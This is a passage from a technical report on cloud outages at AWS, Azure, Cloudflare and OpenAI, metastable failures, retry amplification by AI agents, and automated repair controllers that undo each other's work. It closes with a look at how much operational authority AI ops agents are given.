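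The constant switching gave the health check system more work, which delayed its checks. The delays set off an automatic failover that took whole groups of data centres out of use for some load balancers. Customers saw connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic.

Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic failover, which restored all the healthy capacity and stopped the errors. They turned the failover on again at 2:09 PM, once EC2 had recovered. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way. The limit will reduce the damage when health checks mistake healthy servers for failed ones, but it won't make the checks more accurate.

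Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) points out that the new limit is itself more automation. Such automation removes a familiar type of failure but introduces a rarer one that can be much worse. The post doesn't object to the limit, but recommends investing equally in manual controls, such as the switch that turned off the failover, and in people who know when to use them.

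Health checks contributed to two Microsoft outages in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. On 29 September, an update cleared the caches of an internal service at a busy time, and traffic to a service behind Azure OpenAI rose to about 20 times its normal level. Instances of that service could no longer connect to their database. Their health check required a database connection, so the platform restarted them, leaving fewer to handle the traffic and the retries. Adding capacity didn't help. The service began to recover only after engineers removed the database requirement from the check, more than five hours after the outage started. On 30 September, network gateways that had restarted during an update passed their health checks before they had their routing settings. The update then moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both.

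### Further down the chain

Several AWS services failed in October because their repairs depended on systems that were already broken. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, replaces a cluster's machines when their login credentials expire without renewal. EC2 couldn't supply new machines, so clusters got stuck halfway through replacement and stopped answering queries. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM on 20 October, but its operators did not finish restoring Redshift clusters until 4:05 AM the next day.

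A backup for a dependency that stops responding doesn't necessarily protect against one that returns invalid data. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. Its designers had prepared for the service that holds account information to stop responding, but the service instead returned invalid data, which the site accepted.

### Outages at Microsoft, Cloudflare and OpenAI

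Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites and applications, had two outages in October. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a protection system releases new settings in stages and checks the servers' health at each stage. Before the outage of 9 October, this system correctly blocked faulty settings. Engineers then cleaned up the settings by hand in a way that bypassed the protection, and servers crashed, mostly in Europe and Africa. Vaccaro's article says the cleanup worked as designed, which doesn't fit Microsoft's account.

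The second outage, on 29 October, was global. Two versions of the control plane had together produced incompatible settings. Servers that loaded them passed every health check because they crashed only later, during a background task. By then the settings had reached the whole network and replaced the "last known good" copy meant for emergencies. The Stack reported that Microsoft needed over eight hours to fully end the disruption.

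Restarting the servers took about 4.5 of those hours. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*, blame a further defect that discarded each server's stored settings, so the servers had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft now tests new settings in an isolated process on every server before applying them. In a test in January 2026, that process crashed on faulty settings as intended, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds. These precautions make updates slower. A customer's change reached the whole network in 5 to 10 minutes before the outage, about 45 minutes after it, and about 20 minutes by March 2026.

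Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which ended up in a file used by Cloudflare's bot detection software. The software normally used about 60 entries and had room for 200, and it crashed when it received a file with more than 200. Vaccaro writes that the software correctly enforced its limit and rejected the file, but Cloudflare's report describes an error that the code failed to handle. If the software had rejected the file properly, it could have kept using the previous one.

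Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database had the new permissions. Good and bad files therefore alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing, which made engineers suspect an attack. Services that relied on the crashed program also failed, including the login page of the dashboard where customers manage their accounts. Cloudflare distributed a good file at 14:30 UTC. Ten minutes later, retries and a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard until engineers gave it more capacity. Cloudflare says it will check files it generates as strictly as files from users.

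A tool for monitoring the Kubernetes control plane caused a failure at OpenAI on 11 December 2024. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the tool made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and that each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster. If the work per request grew in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster ten times as large would produce about a hundred times the load, since ten times as many machines would each send requests that took ten times as much work. The company had tested the tool on a staging cluster and seen no problem.

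OpenAI's services needed the control plane to find each other through DNS. Stored addresses kept them working at first, so the tool's rollout continued to more clusters before anyone could see the harm. As the stored addresses expired over about 20 minutes, services failed, and their requests for new addresses put more load on the control plane. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they couldn't remove the tool without access to the control plane, which was too overloaded for them to reach. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added servers until they could get through. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 PM Pacific time, 80 minutes after customers were first affected, and the last at 7:38 PM.

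### Races, cascades and metastable failures

A race is a failure that depends on the order in which simultaneous actions finish. The table applies this and the earlier definitions to the outages of 2024 and 2025.

| Outage | Race | Cascade through dependencies | Metastable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: DynamoDB's address | yes | yes, to services that use DynamoDB | no |
| AWS: server leases | no | yes, from DynamoDB | yes |
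| AWS: load balancers | partly, as machines entered service before their settings arrived | yes, from Network Manager | unclear |
| Azure, 29 October | none reported | yes, to applications behind Front Door | no |
| Cloudflare | no | yes, including to logins | only the later dashboard overload, possibly |
| OpenAI | no | yes, through DNS | probably not |

The lease failure is the clearest metastable case, since it continued for hours after DynamoDB had returned and ended only when engineers cut the load and emptied the queues. In *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025), Charapko said he would not be surprised if the outage was at least partly metastable. DynamoDB's missing address also outlasted its cause, but no feedback loop was involved, so reducing the load would not have brought the address back.

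The load balancers had a feedback loop in which failed checks created more work, which delayed further checks. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36, an hour before network settings were arriving on time again, so nobody knows whether it would have continued without the original problem. OpenAI's outage also had a feedback loop, involving requests for new addresses. But the monitoring tool was still running during the worst of the outage, and clusters began to recover as soon as engineers regained control and could remove it, whereas a metastable failure would have continued after the tool was removed.

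### What carries over to AI agents

No AI agent caused these outages. In Howard's account, engineers used AI only in the investigation afterwards, when they gave the assistant Amazon Q the logs of three systems. It identified a first failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the address had disappeared at 6:48, so it had found an effect of the problem rather than the cause. This still narrowed the search and helped the engineers work out the sequence of events.

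AI agents could share some of these weaknesses. The Enactors had a lock and a check for old plans, but still went wrong because too much time passed between the check and the change. An agent that checks a setting once and then works through a long list of changes has the same weakness. An agent that repairs clusters by replacing their machines would also have been stuck, as Redshift's automation was, while EC2 couldn't supply new ones.

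Vaccaro also argues that agents will multiply such interactions. That may be right, but these cases are not evidence for it. The Azure and Cloudflare outages depended heavily on programming errors, so they are weaker examples of harm from reasonable actions than the lease failure. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because companies report mainly their severe incidents. AWS lists only 18 incident summaries from April 2011 to October 2025.

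Agents might also do better or worse than the software did. The Enactor's code left DynamoDB without any address, and an agent about to do the same might have noticed that something was wrong. But AWS could model the Enactor, find the fault and correct it everywhere within eight days because every copy ran the same fixed code. An agent that decides its steps anew each time has no such code to correct. It could also misread the situation, as experienced engineers did when they spent the first half hour on the wrong fault. If an agent trusted the automatic triage and had permission to act alone, it might have spent that half hour rerouting traffic around a network problem that wasn't causing the outage.

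## Retries and bursts of demand from agents

Several layers of software often sit between an agent and a database, and each may retry on its own. Suppose a search tool sends a query up to three times before it reports an error, the software library that the agent uses calls the tool up to three times, and the agent's own loop calls the library up to three times. If the database never answers, one request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries. The engineering blog tianpan.co gives the same figure for a similar stack, in which each layer's setting looks reasonable by itself. The total could be higher, because some engineers count only the repeats. Three retries after a first attempt make four attempts per layer, or 64 queries across three layers.

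Extra layers of retries add few database queries while failures are rare. The table shows the average number of database queries per request, assuming each query fails independently with the same probability.

| Queries that fail | One layer of three attempts | Three layers of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

A team that tests its agent while 2 percent of queries fail will see no difference between the two designs. The difference appears during an outage, when the database has the least spare capacity. For a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second, going from one layer of retries to three lowers the upper limit of the stable state from 333 requests a second to 37, according to the formula of Huang and colleagues.

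Long tasks also fail more often than short ones. If an agent makes ten tool calls and each has a 2 percent chance of failing, about 18 percent of runs will include at least one failed call. If the user then restarts the task, the agent repeats the calls that had succeeded, and every layer resets its count of attempts.

In the agent's own loop, a model decides whether and how to retry. Unlike a retry limit written in ordinary code, that decision can vary with small changes to the prompt. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested models on tool calls that had timed out. The models could retry safely by reusing an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt described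 it as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. In another test, though, Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the prompt listed retrying as the first option.

### Four behaviours and the loops they can start

Charapko and colleagues describe four ways in which agents differ from earlier clients of a database. They focus on the execution control system, which decides which accepted queries run and when. It issues a limited number of tickets, each letting one query run. It also moves queries that take longer than a set time, such as 10 milliseconds, to a separate queue with lower priority, so that quick lookups don't wait behind large reports.

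Designers of such systems assume that a client whose query fails will either wait before sending it again or give up. An agent may instead try to solve the problem by rewriting the query. Suppose it replaces a quick lookup that timed out with a join, which combines several tables. The database correctly moves the join to the long queue, but it times out there too, so the agent rewrites the query again. The database then receives a series of queries that seem unrelated and need different amounts of computing resources, even though one agent is sending them all to answer one question.

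Databases also depend on some regularity in what clients request. They keep recently used data in memory because clients usually request it again. But an agent writes its queries afresh each time, so the same task can produce a query that requires little work on one occasion and a lot on another. A rewritten query may use data that clients rarely request, which the database has to read from disk. To make room for this data in memory, the database drops data that other clients need. Their queries then go to disk as well and take longer, more of them time out, and agents rewrite those too. Agents that change the same records may also lock them in different orders and end up waiting for each other. If they respond by starting more attempts in parallel, they compete for even more locks.

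Engineers plan capacity assuming that requests arrive at a fairly steady rate. An agent that splits a task among sub-agents can send dozens of database operations within milliseconds and then none, a pattern known as fan-out. The burst fills the queue and uses up the tickets for short queries, so the database drops later queries or moves them to the long queue. Agents treat the dropped queries as errors and retry them, which fills the queue again.

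A limited supply of tickets is enough only if each is returned quickly. A database with 100 tickets can run 10,000 queries a second if each query holds a ticket for 10 milliseconds, but only 20 if agents hold each ticket for five seconds. An agent may hold a ticket this long because it pauses in the middle of a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all) while its model generates the next step. The execution control system classifies queries by elapsed time, so it treats the waiting agent as a long query, although the agent is using almost no processor time. Short queries that need data the agent has locked must wait, so they end up in the long queue too. When the system drops long queries to save capacity, more agents get errors and retry.

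To study these loops, Charapko and colleagues propose a simulated agent with a "frustration" index, a counter that rises whenever the database rejects a query, lets it time out or moves it to the long queue, and resets after a success. At low values, the agent waits and retries. At moderate values, it rewrites the query, usually into a broader one that uses more computing resources. At high values, it sends several queries in parallel to different parts of the data. Every query carries a label for the task it came from, so researchers can reconstruct the whole tree of retries. They can also adjust the thresholds and the number of parallel queries to represent anything from a well-behaved client to a destructive one.

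The model assumes that agents escalate, so it can show how escalation would affect a database, but not whether agents actually escalate. Charapko and colleagues plan to set the model's values by tracing real agents, and then replay the worst cases on databases such as MongoDB.

Their simulations so far concern the execution control system itself. In one, the short and long queues each adjusted their own number of tickets to improve their performance. The long queue took more tickets, and its queries used processor time that the short ones needed. The short queue then took more tickets to keep up, and both kept adding tickets until they hit their limits. Murat Demirbas, one of the three researchers, later wrote on his blog that the queues can hand out tickets very quickly in this state while little work gets done. The loop came from two sensible scheduling rules and did not require agents.

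### Measured agent traffic

Charapko and colleagues take their figures on agents from *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025). Some of these figures come from Neon, a database service that lets users create branches, which are separate copies for trying out changes. Agents there created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, which undo changes. Liu and colleagues mention this in passing and don't give the number of users or the period. The figures are also weak evidence about retries under overload, because an agent that tries a change on five branches and discards four may be working as intended.

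Liu and colleagues also measured how much agents repeat themselves. They had GPT-4o-mini make 50 independent attempts at each question in BIRD, a test in which models translate questions into database queries. They compared the queries' sub-plans, which are the steps a database would take to answer them, such as scanning a table or joining two. Often fewer than 10 to 20 percent of the sub-plans of a given size were distinct, so each distinct sub-plan appeared at least five to ten times on average.

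This complicates the claim that agents' queries are unpredictable, because whole queries can differ while most of their parts repeat. A filter that compares whole queries would miss the repetition, but a system that stores partial results could reuse them. The researchers chose to make 50 attempts, but developers also have a reason to make repeated attempts, since additional requests raised the success rate by 14 to 70 percent in these tests. A single agent created less load. In 44 runs on tasks that each involved two databases, OpenAI's o3 model averaged about 13 queries per run, or about 10 when the prompt contained hints about the data.

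Production data from 2026 only partly supports the four behaviours. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests made to language models over two weeks on a large agent platform. The median task needed only two requests, but the busiest 5 percent of sessions produced 56 percent of the traffic. Of all pairs of requests that followed from the same earlier request, only 0.225 percent overlapped and 84 percent started more than ten seconds apart, so simultaneous fan-out to sub-agents was rare on this platform. Databases could still have received bursts, because one answer from a model can contain several tool calls.

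*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a day of traffic from three other deployed agents. One of them searched the web before answering questions. About 27 percent of its distinct queries recurred in different sessions, and these made up 67 percent of all its searches. There is better evidence that agents hold resources while they wait. In the median session of a coding agent, the model and its tools ran only 20 percent of the time, but the agent kept its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs commands, for the whole session. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. An idle sandbox takes up memory, but it doesn't block other clients as a database lock would.

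According to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), agents now build 80 percent of databases and 97 percent of database testing and development environments. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the share of databases built by agents on Neon, which Databricks owns, rose from 0.1 percent to 80 percent. These are a vendor's figures, and they measure the number of databases rather than load, so a short-lived test database counts as much as one that serves a company for years.

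### Retry loops and overload in experiments

Real agents sometimes get stuck in retry loops. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code with openly available models. On a set of data analysis tasks, the Gemma model without its reasoning mode attempted 2,757 file edits, and 95.4 percent of them failed. Its runs averaged 109 turns, compared with 18 when the reasoning mode was on, and one run lasted 786 turns. No other combination of model and tasks produced such a severe loop. The failures came from problems with the edits themselves, not from an overloaded server.

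The same study also shows agents overloading a shared server. A server that runs a language model keeps each agent's context in memory so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. With 15 agents at work, Yuan and colleagues found that the server could reuse 99 percent of the text it needed. With 20 agents, the contexts no longer all fit in memory, and the figure fell to 17 percent. The server also wrote each answer more slowly, at 17 tokens (pieces of words) a second instead of 30. The overload is abrupt, but the results only compare different numbers of agents. To test for a metastable failure, researchers would have to go from 15 agents to 20 and back, and see whether the server recovered.

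No published experiment appears to have shown real language-model agents causing a metastable failure. The closest is the vLLM collapse in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, where the clients were scripts that retried by a fixed rule. New calls normally arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity. The researchers raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 0.6 for 12 minutes. Without retries, the service recovered within those 12 minutes. With three retries allowed, each call led to four attempts, which kept the load at about 2.4 times capacity. Clients then received no answers to the calls they made in those 12 minutes, unless the server was told to cancel abandoned calls. This happened with all three language models tested.

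These clients did nothing specific to agents. They retried much as OpenAI's standard software library does, with one more retry than its default. Agents that call a model through such a library share the risk even if they never rewrite a request or start a sub-agent. However, the clients gave up on an answer after two minutes, whereas the library by default waits up to ten minutes for the next piece of it. If a client waited ten minutes, the same loop could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes. The claim that rewriting and fan-out would make a collapse more likely is still an inference.

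### How separate clients fall into step

Retries and bursts do more damage when many clients act at the same moment. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, showed why clients with separate timers can start acting together, even though engineers often assume they will stay spread out. Each router on their laboratory's network sent an update every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, all the routers were sending their updates together.

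In their model, a router sets its timer for the next update only after it has finished its current work, including processing any updates that arrive while it is busy. If two routers send at nearly the same time, each also has to process the other's update, so they finish together and set their timers together. With 0.11 seconds of work per update, a cluster of ten routers is busy for 1.1 seconds. The cluster therefore takes slightly longer over each round than a lone router, and its sending time drifts later until it coincides with that of other routers, which then join the cluster.

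Small random differences in timing can break a cluster up again. Whether clusters grow or dissolve depends partly on the number of routers, and adding a single router can turn completely scattered traffic into completely synchronized traffic. Preventing synchronization takes a surprisingly large random delay. For routers that needed 0.3 seconds to process an update, Floyd and Jacobson calculated that the delay had to be at least a second.

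Clients can also synchronize because they follow the same clock or wait for the same server. Floyd and Jacobson mention users who downloaded a weather map every hour on the hour. In an early version of the Sprite operating system, clients checked their file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many clients tried to recover at once, which delayed the recovery.

Agents that run on a schedule could synchronize in the same way. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 88 percent of recurring automated tasks belonged to groups that typically repeated every 30 minutes or less. Automated tasks were spread fairly evenly over the day, though a daily pattern is too coarse to show whether many started in the same second. But while an agent worked through tool calls on its own, the time between model requests varied widely, with a median of 8 seconds and one interval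 in ten longer than 51 seconds. This variation is much larger than the fractions of a second that kept the routers synchronized, so agents that start together probably don't stay synchronized for long.

A shared signal can still make agents send requests at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes agents that lose access to the same model provider and all retry at a fixed interval, such as one second. In its simulation, 100 agents switch to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even if the requests were perfectly spaced, the provider would need more than six minutes to accept one from each agent. If all 100 retried every second, it would receive 6,000 requests a minute.

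Agents may also react alike because they run on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A company that buys models from several suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects. However, both studies looked at answers to questions, and agents that make the same mistakes don't necessarily act at the same time.

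Some experiments test more directly how agents share a limited resource. They use the El Farol bar problem, in which everyone wants to go to a bar but nobody enjoys it when it is crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a resource with only one or two units available. They calculated that if agents made requests at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, three agents would overload a capacity of one in 26 percent of rounds, and four would overload a capacity of two in 31 percent. The actual agents overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds when they used smaller models and 72.5 percent when they used larger ones, although Mori and Johnson note that they did not fully control this comparison.

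Their explanation is that agents that reason in similar ways about the same history make the same choice at the same time. The overload rates alone do not prove this, because agents that made too many requests would also cause overloads. For example, if the capacity is one request per round and three agents each independently make a request half the time, half the rounds are overloaded. The scoring also rewarded agents for not making a request in a round that was overloaded anyway, so they had no direct reason to prevent overloads.

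Other versions of the game had milder results. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents could talk to each other, and according to Mori and Johnson, attendance stayed only slightly above capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gave seven agents, built on small and old models, a resource with room for one to six of them. When there was plenty of room, overloads almost disappeared.

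### When adapting to errors helps

Charapko and colleagues see a danger in agents that respond to an error by trying something else. *Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, presents the same behaviour as a strength. If a service changes the format it accepts, an ordinary program will keep sending the old format and failing, but an agent can read the error message, correct its request and succeed. It can also search for a file that has moved, or notice that a response marked as an error contains the information it needed. The essay accepts that an agent's steps may vary, but argues that the outcome is predictable because the agent keeps working towards its goal.

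The essay supports this only with examples, and the 786-turn run shows that an agent can also keep working without making progress. But the advantage is real for the errors the essay describes. A wrong format or a missing file has nothing to do with how busy the system is. The corrected request uses about as many resources as the failed one, and the agent stops retrying once it succeeds. A program that could only repeat the failed request would send more useless requests.

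The warning from Charapko and colleagues applies when the system is short of capacity. In that case, rewriting a query helps only if the new version takes less work to run, and a broader query or several parallel ones make the shortage worse. GitHub Next also praises agents for switching to another service when one doesn't respond, which works as long as the other service has spare capacity. If many agents switch at once to a service that is already busy, they can start a cascading failure.

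Further tests in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* suggest how large a burst must be before retries prevent recovery, again with scripted clients and only one run for each combination. A burst of 1.5 times capacity left the server with about 54 seconds of work, well within the clients' two-minute limit, and the service recovered in four minutes with all three models, whether or not clients retried. The burst of 2.7 times capacity left about 182 seconds of work, and with retries the service didn't recover during the test. A burst of twice the capacity left 107 seconds of work, close to the limit. With retries, the service recovered with two of the models but not the third. In the two cases where it recovered, clients eventually received an answer to every call they made after the burst, compared with 97 to 98 percent without retries, but recovery took two to three minutes longer.

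An agent that receives only a timeout can't tell whether its request was at fault or the system was overloaded. GitHub Next recommends that services return detailed reasons when they reject a request, so that agents can correct it. A service could also return an error that states it is overloaded and when to try again, but whether the agent waited would still depend on its model.

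## Automated repairs that undo each other

A repair changes the system itself, whereas a retry repeats the same request to a struggling system. The repair therefore also changes the measurements that other repair programs depend on.

A program that repairs infrastructure works as a controller. It repeatedly measures some quantity, compares it with a goal, and acts to reduce the difference. In Kubernetes, for example, if an operator has asked for five copies of a service and one crashes, a controller starts another. Engineers can usually get such a loop to settle if the quantity responds only to the controller and to events unrelated to the controller. That condition fails when a second controller's actions disturb what the first one measures.

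*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) gives an example with two companies. One runs an application on two rented servers, and once a minute its load balancer moves traffic towards the less loaded server. The other owns the servers, and once a minute its power optimizer speeds up busy processors and slows down idle ones. When server 1 gets slightly more than its share of work, the load balancer moves some of it to server 2 and the optimizer makes server 1 faster. Either response alone would have restored the balance, but together they overshoot. A minute later server 1 has too little work, so the load balancer sends it more and the optimizer slows it down.

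The table shows how much busier server 1 is than server 2, in percentage points, if each controller corrects 120 percent of the difference it measures. The numbers are invented.

| Minute | One controller | Both controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −27.4 |

A single controller corrects 120 percent of the difference each minute, which overshoots a little but still shrinks the difference to a fifth of its size. Two controllers together correct 240 percent, so the difference grows by 40 percent each minute. In Ford's example, all the traffic ends up swinging from one server to the other, which halves the system's capacity.

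Ford calls the example contrived and admits that engineers might catch this loop in testing. He worries more about loops that nobody can look for. Control theory has methods for proving that several controllers will settle into a stable state, but most of these methods require someone who can describe all the controllers, and companies keep theirs secret.

### What a metastable fault is

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of such loops. The 2025 model by some of the same researchers showed that a metastable failure needs a feedback cycle, and the new theory describes what kind. In the paper, "agent" means any process that sends and receives messages, such as a server. The term has nothing to do with AI there, so "component" is a safer word.

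The theory measures how far each component is from a good state using a potential function *f*, which is zero in good states and positive in all others. For a program that has to keep ten servers running, *f* could be the number of servers missing. The component's own actions must never increase *f*, so only the environment, meaning everything outside the component, can increase it.

A component is a stabilizing system if, under some condition *E* on its environment, *f* eventually reaches zero and stays there for as long as *E* holds. An overloaded server is stabilizing in this sense because it will clear its queue if less work arrives than it can handle.

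Several stabilizing components are compatible if a single *E* exists such that, for every component *j*:

if *E* holds and *f*ᵢ = 0 for every component *i* that acts on *j*, then eventually *f*ⱼ = 0, and it stays there

This requirement rules out goals that cannot be met together. If one program is set to maintain at least twelve servers and another at most ten, they will undo each other's changes indefinitely because their goals conflict.

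An action by component 1 is destabilizing for component 2 if, in some possible state and with a compatible environment, it has one of these effects:

*f*₂(after) > *f*₂(before), or *f*₂(after) = *f*₂(before) > 0

The action either makes component 2 worse off or leaves an existing problem as bad as it was. A metastable fault is a cycle of compatible components in which each can take a destabilizing action against the next. A metastable failure occurs if the environment behaves well from some point on, but some component's potential stays positive forever or keeps returning to a positive value.

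A fault doesn't always lead to a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order of events. There is always a metastable fault between a server and clients that retry, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the server could escape a retry storm by keeping retries in a separate queue and answering original requests first. The cycle would still exist, but the answers would arrive in time to stop the retries.

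### Why a failure needs a fault

The main theorem states that compatible stabilizing components can't have a metastable failure unless they have a metastable fault. Suppose there is no fault. From any component, we can step back to one that can destabilize it, then to one that can destabilize that one, and so on. Since there are finitely many components and no cycle, we must eventually reach a component that nothing can destabilize. If no other component acts on it, it settles by itself. Otherwise, every action on it reduces its potential until that potential reaches zero.

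Once this component has settled, it counts as part of a well-behaved environment for the others. They have no cycle among them either, so by the same argument another of them settles. Repeating the argument shows that every potential eventually reaches zero, so there was no metastable failure.

The proof assumes that every component has a potential function, and the researchers leave open whether every system that recovers by itself can be described this way. It also assumes that components keep acting and that their joint actions are serializable, meaning that simultaneous actions have the same result as the same actions taken one at a time in some order. Without serializability, one couldn't attribute a change in potential to a particular action.

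The proof needs more care where it concludes that a potential that keeps falling must reach zero. This is true if the potential counts whole things, such as requests or servers, as it does in the paper's examples. But a quantity like temperature could fall by smaller and smaller amounts without ever reaching zero.

The theorem is more useful for ruling failures out than for predicting them. If engineers check components in pairs and find no cycle of destabilizing actions, they can exclude a metastable failure in the system as modelled. They learn much less from finding a cycle, because many healthy systems will contain one. An action counts as destabilizing even if it only leaves a problem unsolved.

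### Servers that took turns sleeping

Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply the theory to an internal incident report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent it a heartbeat, a short message showing that the server was still running. When a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager sent it a sleep command and woke an idle server to replace it.

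Then some servers crashed. The number of active servers swung up and down, and kept swinging after the crashed servers had recovered. The network was delivering messages normally, and nothing in the code of the manager or the servers pointed to a cause.

This had two hidden causes. An overloaded server missed its heartbeats, for instance because serving players took up all the processor time. Servers also took much longer to wake than to fall asleep, because waking could involve setting up a virtual machine.

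The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The players' load needs ten servers, the manager checks heartbeats every ten seconds, and servers go to sleep immediately and take 30 seconds to wake.

| Second | Event | Active servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two servers crash | 8 |
| 10 | The manager orders two replacements | 8 |
| 20 | Three overloaded servers miss heartbeats; the manager puts them to sleep and orders three more | 5 |
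| 30 | The other five miss heartbeats; the manager puts them to sleep and orders five more | 0 |
| 40 | The first two replacements wake, already overloaded | 2 |
| 50 | The manager replaces those two; the next three wake | 3 |
| 60 | The manager replaces those three; the next five wake | 5 |
| 70 | The manager replaces those five | 0 |
| 80 | Two servers wake, and the pattern repeats | 2 |

From second 10 onwards, the active servers and those waking up always total ten. The manager has ordered enough servers, but they are never all active at once.

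In this case, the servers' potential is the number of additional active servers they need to escape overload. The manager's potential is the number of servers missing according to the heartbeats it receives. The two are compatible because, with ten active servers, the heartbeats arrive and the manager doesn't put any servers to sleep. But a missed heartbeat raises the manager's potential, and a sleep command raises the servers' potential, which completes the cycle.

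### Waiting before taking a server away

The redesigned manager follows two rules. It treats destabilizing actions as provisional, and it lets stabilizing actions take effect first. When a server misses its heartbeats, the manager still wakes a replacement immediately, but it holds back the sleep command and lets the suspect server keep working. The delay must satisfy:

delay before sleep > wake-up time + timeout

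With the numbers above, this means waiting more than 40 seconds. Suppose the manager waits 45. The eight remaining servers keep working, and at second 40 the first two replacements join them, which ends the overload. By second 60, the other replacements have arrived and 18 servers are active. The delayed sleep commands take effect at seconds 65 and 75, leaving ten servers active.

The manager has to make the delay slightly longer than the wake-up time plus the timeout, because replacements that are waking at the same time can be up to one timeout apart. A delay only slightly longer than the wake-up time would keep an overloaded server awake until its own replacement woke, but other replacements might still be waking. Suppose one overloaded server times out at second 1 and two crashed servers time out at second 9. The first replacement wakes at second 31 and the other two replacements at second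 39. With a delay of 32 seconds, the overloaded server would go to sleep at second 33, while the cluster was still two servers short, and the rest would go on missing heartbeats.

The old manager recorded only whether a server was active or idle. The new one also needs to record which servers are waking up and which are still working but due to sleep. Otherwise, it could send a wake-up command to a server that was already running, which would add no capacity. If no idle server is available, the manager keeps the suspect server and tries again until a replacement appears or the heartbeats return.

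The designer has to know that sleeping removes capacity and waking adds it, and has to measure how long waking takes, but doesn't need to know why the heartbeats went missing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that the redesigned manager recovers from any state that a temporary wave of crashes could leave behind, whether or not overload stops heartbeats.

They had the incident report when they designed it, so this wasn't a blind test, and the proof concerns a model rather than the platform's production system. The model assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, whereas a real server with a long queue might keep missing heartbeats for a while. It also assumes that commands always arrive and that the manager itself isn't overloaded. The delay also means that the cluster briefly pays for 18 servers to do the work of ten, and that a server that really is broken stays in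 service longer.

Engineers can sometimes remove a fault altogether. For the empty cache described earlier, the researchers suggest that the web server exempt a random share of its database requests from timeouts. Some answers would then always reach the cache and refill it.

That approach depends on knowing where the cycle is, and some cycles involve things that software designers rarely model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a failure that began when an air conditioner broke down. A processor overheated, so a thermal manager put its server to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it too hot. Their list of earlier incidents also includes Ford's load balancer and power optimizer, although Ford presented that case as an illustration.

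### What operations agents are allowed to do

AI agents can get stuck undoing each other's repairs only if they have permission to make changes. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems that use language models to operate online services. They classified each system by how much it did during its evaluation without a new human decision. Fourteen only gave advice. Six chose their own queries to investigate a problem but changed nothing. Two could make changes within narrow limits, but neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

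The audit leaves out systems known only from marketing, so commercial products may have more freedom than it suggests. Microsoft's agent for Azure, for example, can carry out repairs without approval. Other companies emphasize investigation. Datadog says its Bits AI SRE investigates alerts on its own and identifies fixes, and Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* describes how the agent Devin investigates production alerts and learns whom to notify.

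Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes in more detail an agent that responds first when the company's systems for testing and releasing code fail. The agent can consult logs, metrics, code and Kubernetes, and it posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It advises engineers when to take part of a cluster out of use, and it most often proposes fixes as code changes for a person to review. In one incident, the agent traced about 44 missing tests to a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off, and an engineer asked a colleague to switch it back.

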